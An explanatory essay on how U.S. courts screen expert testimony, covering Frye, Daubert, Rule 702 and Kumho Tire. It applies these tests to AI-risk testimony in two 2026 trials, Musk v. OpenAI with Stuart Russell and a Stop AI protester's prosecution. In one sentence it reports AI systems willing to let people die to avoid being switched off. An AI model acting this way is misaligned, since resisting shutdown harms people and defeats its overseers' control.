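# How courts decide what counts as expert testimony, and how testimony about AI would fare

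## The legal tests and the idea of expertise behind them

Expert testimony is a witness's opinion drawn from specialised knowledge, as opposed to an account of something the witness saw or heard. American courts depend on it for matters such as the causes of disease, the value of land and the meaning of drug dealers' slang, and over about a century they have developed rules for deciding who may give it. Under *Frye v. United States* (1923), the test was whether scientists generally accepted the witness's method. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to assess the method's reliability themselves. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern proof in federal trials, now lists what a party must show before its expert may give an opinion.

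Public argument about artificial intelligence relies heavily on experts, and they disagree. Some make a catastrophe claim, which is that AI may cause human extinction or a disaster of comparable scale. Others, or sometimes the same people, make a capability claim, which is that an AI system can, or soon will, perform a stated task. People with distinguished careers take opposite sides on both, so a listener can't settle either claim by reputation alone. Judges have long faced the same problem with other sciences, and they have had to decide by a deadline.

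### Why experts may give opinions, and why a judge screens them

An ordinary witness may report what they perceived and draw inferences that anyone might draw. The drafting committee's notes to the federal rule, which accompany the official text in the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), illustrate the limit with a Tennessee case from 1992. A lay witness may say that a stain looked like blood, but only a qualified expert may say that bruising around the eyes points to a fractured skull, because that inference takes reasoning that only specialists have mastered. Experts also need not have witnessed the events they testify about. For example, a pathologist can give an opinion on the cause of death after reading a file.

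That freedom creates a difficulty because jurors who lack the knowledge an expert provides are also badly placed to notice when a method is worthless or a conclusion goes further than the method supports. The committee gave this reason for screening expert testimony when it last amended the rule. In an earlier note, it also worried that jurors might defer to experts. It saw much merit in never using the word "expert" in front of the jury, in case the court seemed to be vouching for the witness.

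So the judge first decides whether the jury may hear the evidence at all. Lawyers call this question admissibility, and the judge's duty to decide it gatekeeping. If the evidence is admitted, the jury decides how far to believe it, which is a question of weight. Like the jurors, the judge usually has no expertise in the field.

### From Frye to Daubert

In 1922 James Alphonso Frye stood trial for murder in Washington, D.C. His lawyers called William Moulton Marston, a psychologist with a Harvard law degree, to report the result of a lie-detector test he had given Frye. The test was based on the theory that lying, unlike telling the truth, takes effort, and that this effort causes a characteristic rise in systolic blood pressure. The trial judge refused to let Marston testify or run the test in front of the jury. The jury convicted Frye of second-degree murder.

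The appeal rested on that refusal alone, and the appeals court decided it in a 669-word opinion, which Lepore (2015) reprints in full in *On Evidence*. The court wrote that a scientific principle passes through a "twilight zone" between experiment and demonstration. It said courts should admit testimony deduced from the principle only once the principle has "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". The blood-pressure test had not yet gained that acceptance among physiologists and psychologists.

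The court did not poll the field, but in 1927 the legal scholar C. T. McCormick asked 88 members of the American Psychological Association whether deception tests were accurate enough for judges and jurors to consider. Lepore reports that eighteen said yes, thirteen said no and seven were doubtful. Fewer than half of those who answered were in favour, which suggests that the court had judged the field's opinion about right. But a ruling of "not generally accepted" can hide the fact that supporters outnumber opponents, as they did here.

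General acceptance was the dominant test for seventy years. When the Federal Rules of Evidence took effect in 1975, Rule 702 provided only that a qualified witness could testify if specialised knowledge would help the jury. Its drafters did not mention *Frye*, and courts disagreed about whether the old test still applied.

*Daubert* settled the point. The plaintiffs blamed birth defects on Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug taken during pregnancy. Their experts relied on animal studies, on the drug's chemical structure and on a fresh analysis of existing epidemiological data. The trial court held that scientists did not generally accept these as ways of proving causation, excluded the testimony, and gave judgment to the manufacturer without a trial. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected *Frye* as the sole test, finding no trace of it in Rule 702 and thinking it too rigid for a code that was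 otherwise liberal about opinions. But the justices also read the rule's words "scientific" and "knowledge" as a limit. Testimony has to be reliable as well as relevant, and the trial judge has to make sure of it. To help, the Court offered what lawyers now call the Daubert factors:

1. Testability: someone can check the theory or technique against the facts, or already has.
2. Peer review and publication: other specialists have had the chance to find the mistakes.
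3. Known or potential error rate: there is some measure of how often the technique gives a wrong answer.
4. Standards and controls: set procedures govern the work, so that the result depends less on who does it.
5. General acceptance: the relevant scientific community regards the technique as sound, which was the whole of *Frye* and is now one consideration among several.

The Court meant the list to be flexible, and no single factor is decisive. Still, *Daubert* greatly changed the judge's job. The National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter of the reference manual on science for federal judges, describes a judge under *Frye* as able to "count heads" among scientists. *Daubert* requires judges to understand the science well enough to assess it themselves. Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissenting from this part of the decision, objected that it required judges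 to become "amateur scientists".

The Bendectin plaintiffs won a new rule but lost their case under it. When the case returned to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, the judges again excluded the plaintiffs' experts. The experts had done their research for the lawsuit, nobody had peer reviewed it, and they had not properly explained their method. Two later Supreme Court decisions completed the doctrine. *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) addressed conclusions that the data do not support, and *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) addressed experts who are not scientists.

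### Rule 702, clause by clause

The current rule has an opening condition and four lettered clauses. If the other side objects, the proponent (the party offering the expert) must satisfy every part of the rule that the objection covers.

An expert witness must first be qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. Courts interpret this requirement generously. The National Academies chapter describes a kidnapping case in which an engineer with nearly three decades at Ford identified the make, model and year of a vehicle from surveillance video. In another case, about sewage at an apartment complex, an appeals court saw no reason to disqualify an environmental consultant merely because he had not specialised in apartment complexes.

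Clause (a) requires that the expert's knowledge help the jury understand the evidence or decide a fact in issue. In *Daubert* the Court called this requirement "fit". In its example, knowledge of the moon's phases can help a jury decide whether a certain night was dark but cannot, without further evidence, help them decide whether a man behaved strangely that night because the moon was full. For the same reason, a forecast of human extinction, however well founded, would not help a jury decide whether a chatbot's maker had failed to warn one customer about one defect.

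Clause (b) requires testimony to rest on sufficient facts or data, which the committee describes as a matter of quantity. In a suit against the Union Pacific railroad, two experts attributed a man's mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, to fibres that his father had brought home on his work clothes. They did not have enough data to support this, because neither had any information about how much asbestos the father was exposed to at work, or how much, if any, reached the son.

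Clause (c) requires reliable principles and methods, and the Daubert factors bear mainly on this requirement. The committee added questions from other decisions: whether the opinion grew out of research done independently of the lawsuit, whether the expert has dealt with the obvious alternative explanations, and whether the field has a record of reaching reliable results for this type of opinion.

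Clause (d) requires that the opinion reflect a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case. An opinion fails this requirement if the expert applies a sound method badly or draws a conclusion that goes beyond what the method supports.

Clauses (b), (c) and (d) date from 2000, when the committee wrote *Daubert* and the two cases that followed it into the text. An amendment in 2011 changed only the style. The December 2023 amendment put the proponent's burden of proof into the rule itself, because many judges had been overlooking it, and reworded clause (d). That clause used to require that the expert had "reliably applied" the method. It now applies to the opinion itself, a change meant to address experts who overstate what their method can support.

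Forensic science prompted that second change. Capra (2024), the law professor who serves as the committee's reporter, recalls a conversation with Eric Lander, whose presidential science council was reviewing forensic testimony. Lander wanted the committee to issue a note setting standards for forensic evidence. When he learned that a note has to accompany an amendment, he suggested that the committee "change a comma" so that it could issue one. Capra told him that this would not work either, because notes explain real changes to the text, but the council's report persuaded Capra that some action was necessary.

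Two other rules often come up alongside this one. Rule 703 allows an expert to rely on inadmissible facts or data, such as other people's reports, if experts in the field would reasonably rely on that kind of material. Rule 403 allows a judge to exclude any relevant evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as proof.

### What "more likely than not" applies to

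The party offering expert testimony must persuade the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements. Lawyers call this standard a preponderance of the evidence.

The judge must find it more likely than not that the expert's opinion comes from a reliable method, reliably applied. The rule sets no threshold for the probability of the event the expert predicts, though the two are easy to confuse when the expert's subject is itself a probability. An engineer who puts the chance of a dam failing this year at 2 per cent may testify to that figure if the way of arriving at it is probably reliable. Similarly, if a witness put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 per cent, the proponent would have to defend how the witness reached that figure, but would not have to show that a catastrophe was coming. Putting the chance at 90 per cent instead would not make the testimony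 any more admissible.

The proponent does not have to show that the opinion is correct. In both 2000 and 2023 the committee quoted a 1994 appeals decision holding that reliability is a lower standard than correctness. Two experts who contradict each other may both meet it. Admissibility is also separate from what a party must prove to win. A plaintiff who says that a product injured her has to convince the jury that it probably did. Expert testimony that there is only a 5 per cent chance it did may be admissible, but it falls far short of what she must prove.

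Once the judge has found the requirements met, any remaining objections affect how much weight the jury gives the testimony, not whether it is admitted. The committee's example is an expert who has a sufficient basis for an opinion but has not read every study in existence. The other side can raise the omission in cross-examination. Many courts had gone further and treated the sufficiency of an expert's basis as always a question for the jury, and the committee called those rulings incorrect. The mistake is somewhat understandable, since in *Daubert* the justices recommended cross-examination as the way to attack "shaky but admissible evidence", but that advice covers only evidence that is already admissible.

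Not all judges have changed course. IADC's *Supplement to Amended Rule 702 in 2025*, from an association of defence lawyers, lists the Fifth, Eighth, Ninth and Tenth Circuits among the federal appeals courts that apply the amended rule as the committee intended. The law firm Hollingsworth LLP complains that the Fourth Circuit still handed such questions to a jury. These lawyers defend companies and gain from strict screening of experts, but the committee had made the same complaint. The argument continued in July 2026, when a law professors' blog published Reason's *The Second Circuit's Problematic Rule 702 Analysis in its Recent Tylenol Decision*. Whether they screen strictly or not, courts let most experts testify. The committee reviewed the cases after *Daubert* and found in 2000 that exclusion was the exception.

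### Which states still use general acceptance

The federal rules govern only federal courts, and each state chooses its own test. Most have followed *Daubert*. Florida's supreme court adopted it in May 2019, seven months after refusing to, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *About Face! Florida Supreme Court Adopts Daubert Standard* (2019). Maryland's high court adopted it in 2020 by four votes to three, when about forty states had already adopted it, according to The Daily Record's *Md. high court adopts new standard for scientific testimony* (2020).

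Some of the largest states still use *Frye*, including California, New York, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Washington, and so does Minnesota. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Admissibility of Expert Testimony Chart* (2018, updated March 2026) lists all six, though it also still lists Maryland, which has left *Frye*, and New Jersey, which has moved close to *Daubert*. New York applies *Frye* to novel science (Aguiar and DiLeo, *An Analysis of the Frye Standard*). California is harder to classify because it requires general acceptance for new scientific techniques but not for every kind of expert opinion. LexVisio's *The States of Daubert After Florida* (2019) therefore puts it with the states that have a modified *Daubert*. California's rule matters for AI because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there, and testimony about a new way of evaluating their systems could well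 be subject to the general acceptance test in a state court.

*Frye* is no more mechanical in practice than *Daubert*. Washington's supreme court applied it in October 2025 to an industrial hygienist who had estimated past levels of PCBs, a family of toxic chemicals, in the air of a school. The trial judge excluded his estimates, then admitted them after deciding that the exclusion had rested on a misunderstanding of the method. An intermediate court held that two of his three techniques failed the test. In *Erickson v. Pharmacia LLC*, Chief Justice Stephens (2025) wrote for the supreme court that the hygienist's methodology was generally accepted.

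### What the rules take expertise to be

Philosophers who write about testimony ask how a novice can tell a real expert from a confident pretender. Credentials play a small part in the courts' answer. They satisfy the opening condition of Rule 702, and the court then examines the opinion and its support. The Ninth Circuit did not doubt that the Bendectin experts were qualified when it rejected them for the second time. It objected that it had "only the experts' qualifications, their conclusions and their assurances of reliability".

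A judge cannot redo the epidemiology, so he or she has to rely on what an outsider to the field can check: whether anyone has tested the technique, how often it gives wrong answers, whether there is a written procedure, and whether people with no stake in the lawsuit have read the work. These signs are indirect and can mislead, since a journal may publish bad research and a whole field may agree on something that has never worked. Rehnquist's objection also still applies, because interpreting such signs well takes some scientific judgement. But the older test, *Frye*, is also hard for a layman to apply, because it requires picking out the right experts, while *Daubert* requires following their reasoning.

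Under the rules, courts also assess a witness's expertise on each question separately. Edwin Boring of Harvard, one of the psychologists who answered McCormick in 1927, thought that Marston's good results with the lie detector owed more to Marston than to the test. If Boring was right, Marston had a real skill but no method that a court could examine or anyone else could use. A witness can also be qualified on one question and not on another. An engineer who has trained large language models for ten years might easily qualify to explain how training works, but the same experience might not support an opinion on whether such systems will escape human control. Excluding that opinion would not affect the engineer's standing to testify about training.

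The legal tests serve a narrower purpose than finding the truth. Lepore contrasts the law of evidence with history and science, whose practitioners can tolerate uncertainty and wait, while a court has to end the dispute. An expert opinion that a judge excludes may still be true, because the judge has found only that the party offering it failed to show, by the day of the hearing, that it probably came from a reliable method.

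## Two trials in 2026 that heard an expert on AI danger

Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-author of the standard textbook on AI, testified as an expert on the dangers of AI in two San Francisco Bay Area trials in 2026. He testified for Elon Musk in a federal lawsuit over whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and for a protester whom San Francisco prosecuted for blocking the company's front door. In the federal case, the judge explained in writing her ruling on each of his opinions.

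### What Musk's lawyers wanted from Russell

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, claiming that Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, had turned a charity into a business for their own gain, with help from Microsoft. Two claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, went to trial. According to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), Musk wanted the defendants to give the nonprofit up to $150 billion and wanted Altman and Brockman removed. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard the case in Oakland with an advisory jury, whose verdict does not bind the judge.

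Musk could have won on either claim without proving that AI is dangerous. Russell's testimony was meant to help the jury see what was at stake in OpenAI's promises. He summarised it as four opinions, which Gonzalez Rogers set out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026):

1. AI is a powerful and transformative technology.
2. Without more investment and more progress in understanding and controlling AI, it presents substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and systemic effects.
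3. Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at almost everything, despite the safety risks.
4. If nobody adequately addresses the risks of AI, they could become catastrophic.

The last of these is a catastrophe claim in a mild form. It is conditional, and it includes no probability and no date.

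OpenAI asked the judge to exclude all four under *Daubert*, Rule 702 and Rule 403. Its lawyers called Russell a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "dystopian", "speculative" and "alarmist", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. The Midas Project, a campaign group that OpenAI had subpoenaed in the same lawsuit, pointed out that Altman and Russell had both signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Altman's signature was embarrassing for OpenAI, but it could not show that Russell had a reliable method.

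### The order of 25 March

At a hearing on 13 March, OpenAI's lawyer accepted Russell's academic credentials but said his opinions were personal views without enough scientific authority. Gonzalez Rogers indicated that she would probably let him testify. The lawyer then asked her to at least bar the opinion that AGI could threaten humanity's existence. According to Local News Matters, he argued that Russell had no scientific basis for his estimate of the risk and that the subject might make jurors worry about themselves and their families. She agreed to look at that point again.

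In her order twelve days later, Gonzalez Rogers found Russell qualified to speak about AI's power, its risks and the incentives behind it. He had studied AI for nearly fifty years and published extensively on it, including on safety.

She rejected OpenAI's argument that Russell's opinions were irrelevant. He had not offered any opinion on OpenAI's own safety practices, but she thought testimony about the power and risks of AI in general was directly relevant to Musk's theory that OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit. She also did not find the testimony unfairly prejudicial, given that Musk had started a for-profit AI company of his own. She therefore allowed the opinions on AI's power and risks.

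OpenAI also objected that Russell's opinion about incentives rested on his "say-so" and an anonymous news article. Lawyers call a claim that rests only on the speaker's word *ipse dixit*. Gonzalez Rogers was not persuaded, citing Russell's experience in the field, including his work on safety policy, and the evidence he had given of massive private investment in AI.

Gonzalez Rogers excluded only the opinion about catastrophe, for two reasons. The first was that it relied on hearsay, meaning statements made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof of what they assert. Courts usually exclude hearsay because the other side cannot cross-examine whoever made the statement. Russell had cited other people's estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, and Musk's side confirmed at the hearing that Russell did not adopt them as his own opinion. Quoting an earlier case,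 Gonzalez Rogers wrote that an expert cannot be "a conduit or transmitter for testimonial hearsay". The second reason was Rule 403. She held that the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed the opinion's value as proof "to the extent it relies on unsupported assertions of such probabilities".

Rule 703 lets experts rely on other people's figures, but only as a basis for their own opinions. For example, a doctor may rely on a colleague's blood test to reach a diagnosis. But if the doctor only repeats the colleague's diagnosis, the other side has nobody to question about it.

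Gonzalez Rogers treated evidence unrelated to extinction the same way. She excluded a *Wall Street Journal* article about Altman's removal from OpenAI because no witness had written it, but she allowed testimony from Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, about an article Toner had co-written for *The Economist*. She was also willing to accept a debatable number if the witness stood behind it. Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, attributed 50 to 75 per cent of OpenAI's value to Musk's contributions, and OpenAI argued that no science supported this approach. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the issue was not whether she agreed with Wazzan, and found that he had adequately explained the range, in part from Musk's share of the early funding. OpenAI's lawyers could cross-examine Wazzan on how he had reached his estimate. By contrast, Musk's own side said that Russell was not putting forward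 any of the extinction estimates he cited.

OpenAI had also called the catastrophe opinion "speculative and unreliable", but Gonzalez Rogers did not adopt that argument when she excluded the opinion. She did not ask whether anyone could test it, what its error rate might be or whether AI researchers generally accept it. She came closest to judging reliability when she called the probabilities "unsupported". She did not rule on whether the claim of catastrophic risk is scientifically sound.

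### Whether Russell had a figure of his own

Accounts of the hearing conflict over whether Russell endorsed any estimate of the risk. OpenAI's lawyer said that he had determined a risk of 1 to 3 per cent a year over ten years. Musk's side said that he adopted none of the probabilities in dispute, and the judge proceeded on that basis. Strictly, that statement covered only the estimates Russell had cited, so he might still have had one of his own.

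Russell's deposition, the sworn questioning that lawyers conduct before a trial, suggests that he did not. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes from the 2 December 2025 session. A lawyer asked whether there was any scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk of extinction from AGI. Russell called it "the right question" and said that doing so was very difficult, partly because "we don't understand how these systems work". He mentioned the economist Daron Acemoglu's figure of 25 per cent, but said he knew of no basis for it beyond Acemoglu's best guess. He said many leading experts gave numbers in the same range. OpenAI's lawyer may have been converting those numbers, since 1 to 3 per cent a year adds up to roughly 10 to 26 per cent over a decade. The published extracts do not confirm this.

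The only number Russell argued for was the risk he thought people would accept, which was closer to 1 in 100 million a year. He said that nothing he had heard from experts or chief executives gave any reason to think the real risk was near that. This puts him in an awkward position as a witness, because saying that a risk is far above a limit requires at least a rough idea of its size, and the estimates he mentioned came from people who would not be in court. But he also had qualitative evidence, such as AI systems that were willing to let people die to avoid being switched off. An opinion based only on such evidence would have avoided the hearsay objection.

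### The ruling of 30 April and the testimony

Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, tried to introduce the risk of extinction without the numbers. His slide for Russell's testimony referred to a catastrophic event, and OpenAI objected before the jury came in on 30 April. Piedmont Exedra reported that Molo argued Judge Gonzalez Rogers had barred only numerical estimates of the likelihood of extinction, not every reference to the risk. Her written reasons gave his argument some support, since both concerned the probabilities, but she had excluded the opinion as a whole. She ruled that Russell could not discuss a catastrophic or extinction event at all.

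This time her reason was the subject of the lawsuit. Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) quotes her telling the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." She added that a federal court might hold such a trial one day. When Molo insisted that the risk was real, she accepted that he believed it but pointed out that his own client was developing the same technology.

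However, NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that the judge also told Molo that Russell could testify to "the risks I've found credible", which could mean that she had found the risk of extinction not credible. This is weak evidence, because the article gets her name wrong in its first sentence and her written order contains no such finding. The article also quotes her as saying, "There are risks, sure."

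Musk had already testified that AI might cure every disease and make everyone wealthy, but that "it could also kill everyone". He was explaining why he had wanted a charitable AI laboratory, and describing his own motives took no expertise. He could therefore tell the court that AI might cause extinction, while the expert he had hired to talk about AI risk could not.

Russell testified on 4 May. The dangers he described included discrimination, job losses, misinformation, and emotional attachments that lead some chatbot users into psychosis (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*). Much of his testimony was about competition. He said that the first companies to develop AGI might come to control most of the world's economic activity, and that with so much money at stake, safety might become "a secondary consideration". He called making AI safe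 "an unsolved scientific problem", according to Local News Matters. On cross-examination, a lawyer asked whether the same incentives would apply to Musk if Tesla, his car company, was trying to build AGI. Russell said they would, but that he did not know whether Tesla was trying to build it.

He also disclosed his fee of $5,000 an hour. Wang (2026) reported in *Musk v. Altman live updates* that the total was roughly $250,000, or about a fifth of his annual earnings. A large fee can affect the weight of testimony but not its admissibility.

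The jury rejected Musk's suit later that month (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). He had missed the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for suing (Oakland Review of Books, *The billionaires' duel at the courthouse*, 2026). At trial, Microsoft's lawyer had supported this argument with a September 2020 post in which Musk wrote that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Microsoft maintained that Musk had three years to sue, but he did not sue the company until November 2024. Because the jury decided the case on timing, the verdict doesn't show what the jurors thought of Russell's testimony.

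### The prosecution of Wynd Kaufmyn

The danger of AI had a chance of becoming a central issue in the San Francisco case. Stop AI is an activist group that wants a permanent international ban on AI development. On 22 February 2025 its members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's offices, and Wynd Kaufmyn, one of the group's organisers and a former college professor, sat down in front of it with others. Police told them they could keep protesting from the public sidewalk a few feet away. The protesters refused to move, and officers cited them and cut the chain, according to the SF District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*. Prosecutors charged Kaufmyn with four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse.

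Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* explained when the trial began that this defence excuses illegal conduct meant to prevent a more serious harm. The usual example is someone who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard. In California the defendant must show, among other things, that she acted in an emergency, that she had no adequate legal alternative, and that a reasonable person would also have thought the act necessary. If there is no real evidence for one of these elements, the judge can refuse to put the defence to the jury.

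A catastrophe claim is much more relevant to this defence than it was to Musk's lawsuit, because the seriousness of the harm is part of what the jury has to decide. But an expert on AI can supply only part of what this defence needs. Russell could testify about how serious the danger is, but it would be harder for him to show that there was an emergency on that particular day in February, and a computer scientist has no special knowledge of whether a protester had lawful alternatives.

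Russell testified, but neither the District Attorney's statement nor Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports whether Judge Michael Begert allowed the necessity defence or what he let Russell say about catastrophe. Russell's testimony doesn't show that Begert allowed the defence, since a judge may admit evidence about why a defendant acted and still refuse to instruct the jury on necessity. Kaufmyn had also wanted Altman to testify, but the court cancelled her subpoena in December 2025, before the trial.

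The jury found Kaufmyn guilty on all four counts. Begert then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business, which Mishaan attributed to "first amendment issues", meaning the constitutional protection of speech and protest. Kaufmyn received 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven. She also received fines and fees, which she could work off through 128 hours of community service, and she must stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

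Kaufmyn said that the verdict surprised her, given Russell's testimony. But jurors don't explain a guilty verdict, and these jurors could have believed everything Russell said and still convicted her. If Begert did not allow the necessity defence, the danger of AI was not a defence to the charges. If he did, the jurors may have decided that she had legal ways to oppose OpenAI, or that padlocking one door would not prevent a catastrophe.

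## Judging expertise that rests on experience

A judge first decides whether the witness is qualified, and most experts pass this stage easily, even without a degree. The National Academies chapter cites a case in which an FBI agent with twelve years of service qualified as an expert on drug and gang slang because he had interviewed dealers and listened to thousands of recorded conversations.

The expert's experience has to match the subject of the testimony. In a lawsuit over cigarettes with asbestos filters, standard laboratory tests found none of the relevant fibres in a dead smoker's lungs. The plaintiff then hired a specialist in testing building materials, who heated the lung tissue to a high temperature, as he would when testing a brick, and found some. He did not know how laboratories normally test human tissue, and he admitted that the heat could have altered the sample. The Seventh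 Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the decision to exclude his testimony.

Claims about AI often cover several subjects. A machine-learning researcher who says a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon is talking partly about laboratory biology. Claims about AI catastrophes may also depend on computer security, economics and politics, and few people are experts in all of these.

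### The tyre examiner

The leading case on practical expertise is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999). In July 1993 a rear tyre on Patrick Carmichael's minivan blew out. One passenger died and others were severely injured. The Carmichaels sued the tyre's maker and its distributor, relying largely on Dennis Carlson, a tyre failure analyst who was ready to testify that the tyre was defective. Carlson had a master's degree in mechanical engineering and had worked for Michelin for ten years, and the trial judge did not doubt his qualifications.

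The tread had separated from the body of the tyre, and the dispute was over why. Carlson reasoned by elimination. Driving on an underinflated or overloaded tyre produces heat, which can break the bond between tread and body. He said that a tyre abused in this way should show at least two of four signs:

- more tread wear on the shoulder than in the centre
- a groove where the tyre's inner edge has pressed too hard against the wheel
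- deterioration of the sidewalls, such as discoloration
- marks on the rim flange

If he found fewer than two signs, and no less common cause, he concluded that the tyre had a defect.

The Carmichaels' tyre showed all four signs to some degree. It was also bald in places and had at least two badly repaired punctures. Carlson judged each sign too slight to count and blamed a defect. The trial judge excluded his testimony and gave judgment for the defendants. An appeals court reversed because it thought *Daubert* applied only to science, and Carlson was relying on experience.

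All nine justices rejected that distinction. Rule 702 covers technical and other specialised knowledge as well as scientific knowledge, and they saw no clear line between them. The judge must therefore screen every kind of expert, using the Daubert factors where they are a reasonable measure of reliability. The Court gave the example of a perfume tester who can distinguish 140 odours at a sniff. A judge might usefully ask whether others in the trade would regard his preparation as acceptable, even though nobody would expect him to have published his method.

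Eight justices then upheld Carlson's exclusion, while Justice Stevens would have sent that question back to the appeals court. The majority accepted that experts can often identify abuse by looking at a tyre and feeling it, but doubted that Carlson could do so with this one. He claimed to draw conclusions from tiny differences in wear, yet could not say whether the tyre had travelled 10,000 miles or 50,000. When lawyers asked how he could tell an abused tyre from one that only looked abused, he repeatedly cited the subjectiveness of his analysis. He had based his first conclusions on photographs and did not inspect the tyre until the morning of his deposition. Nothing showed that anyone else in the industry used his two-out-of-four test, and no published work validated it.

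As a general standard, the Court required an expert to bring to the courtroom "the same level of intellectual rigor" that experts in the field bring to their ordinary work. It noted that nobody had argued that Carlson, if he had still worked for Michelin, would have reported a defect to the company on these grounds.

A judge could likewise ask whether an AI researcher would have put the same conclusion, on the same evidence, in a report to their employer. This question suits claims about capabilities, since AI companies routinely test what their models can do. It is less useful for claims about catastrophe, because most engineers never have to report on whether their field will end in disaster. Meeting a field's usual standards also proves little if the field itself is unreliable. The Court made a similar point when it said that general acceptance would not help an expert in astrology.

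### What a witness relying on experience must explain

The committee's 2000 note in the U.S. Code confirmed that experience alone can support expert testimony, and said that in some fields it is the main or even only basis for reliable opinions. But a witness who relies mainly on experience must explain how it leads to the conclusion, why it is a sufficient basis for the opinion, and how the witness has applied it reliably to the facts. The judge should not simply take the expert's word for it. The note added that the more subjective and controversial the inquiry, the more likely it is that the judge should exclude the testimony.

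The committee's example is a police officer who interprets coded talk about drugs. The officer can explain that dealers regularly use code words and that he has learned their meanings from long experience of such conversations. In *United States v. Rodriguez* (2020), according to the National Academies chapter, officers also interpreted terms they had first come across in that investigation. They generally did not explain how they had worked out the meanings, and the Ninth Circuit held that the trial judge should not have admitted this testimony.

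In another case that year, an officer testified that the likelihood of a drug cartel using a coerced courier was "almost nil". The Ninth Circuit found that no one had shown how his experience could justify such certainty. An officer may arrest many couriers without learning which of them acted under threat, so even a long career might not teach him how common coercion is.

An engineer with years of experience on today's language models is in much the same position as the *Rodriguez* officers when asked about a system unlike any the engineer has worked on. But judges do not always demand a full explanation. In Musk's lawsuit, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California admitted Russell's opinion on incentives partly because of his experience, citing a case in which forty years in an industry had been enough.

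### When experience produces skill

The committee's note gives judges questions to ask but little help in deciding whether a witness has learned anything from experience. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) addresses that problem. Daniel Kahneman was a psychologist known for demonstrating errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions are often good. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

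Kahneman and Klein concluded that skilled intuition requires a regular environment, in which the things an expert notices are reliably connected to what happens next. The expert also needs to have learned those connections through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Fire commanders can acquire this kind of skill because a burning building is likely to show early signs that it will collapse, and they soon find out whether they have read the signs correctly. People who pick individual stocks generally cannot, because the price already reflects any useful public information. Skill can still develop under some uncertainty, as when a good poker player loses plenty of hands but learns which bets are favourable.

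Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, which made them ill and seemed to confirm his hunches.

An expert's confidence is a poor guide to their skill. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as sure about each new candidate. Jurors may take a witness's confidence as a sign of knowledge.

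Kahneman and Klein also thought that most professionals have real skill in some of their tasks but not in others, which they called fractionated expertise. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Neither the auditor nor an observer can easily tell which tasks the skill covers.

### Which judgements about AI get feedback

AI practitioners are probably also expert in some parts of their work but not others. An engineer who oversees the training of a large model watches measures such as its prediction error, and often learns within hours or days whether a sudden jump was harmless or the start of a failure. After many training runs, that engineer's hunch that a run is failing deserves some trust.

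Nobody has had comparable practice at controlling AI systems that surpass people at almost everything. No researcher has made a series of predictions about whether such systems would stay under control and then found out which were right. This counts against confident reassurance as much as against confident warnings. Researchers get feedback when they try to control today's models, and they may become very good at it, but they can't learn from that experience how far their methods will carry over to much more capable systems.

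Feedback can be missing even from everyday work. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, has run two randomised trials of whether AI tools speed up experienced programmers (METR, 2026). In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 developers on major open-source projects supplied 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task.

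Tasks took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The developers thought AI had made them 20 per cent faster, and Dubach (2026) puts the gap between their estimate and the measured result at 39 percentage points. A likely reason for the gap is that a programmer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long the same task would have taken without it, so years of programming provide little feedback on this comparison.

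The trial was small and tested the tools of early 2025, so it provides little evidence about how much AI helps programmers now. It is better evidence about self-assessment, because even if the true slowdown was only 2 per cent, the developers' own estimates were very inaccurate.

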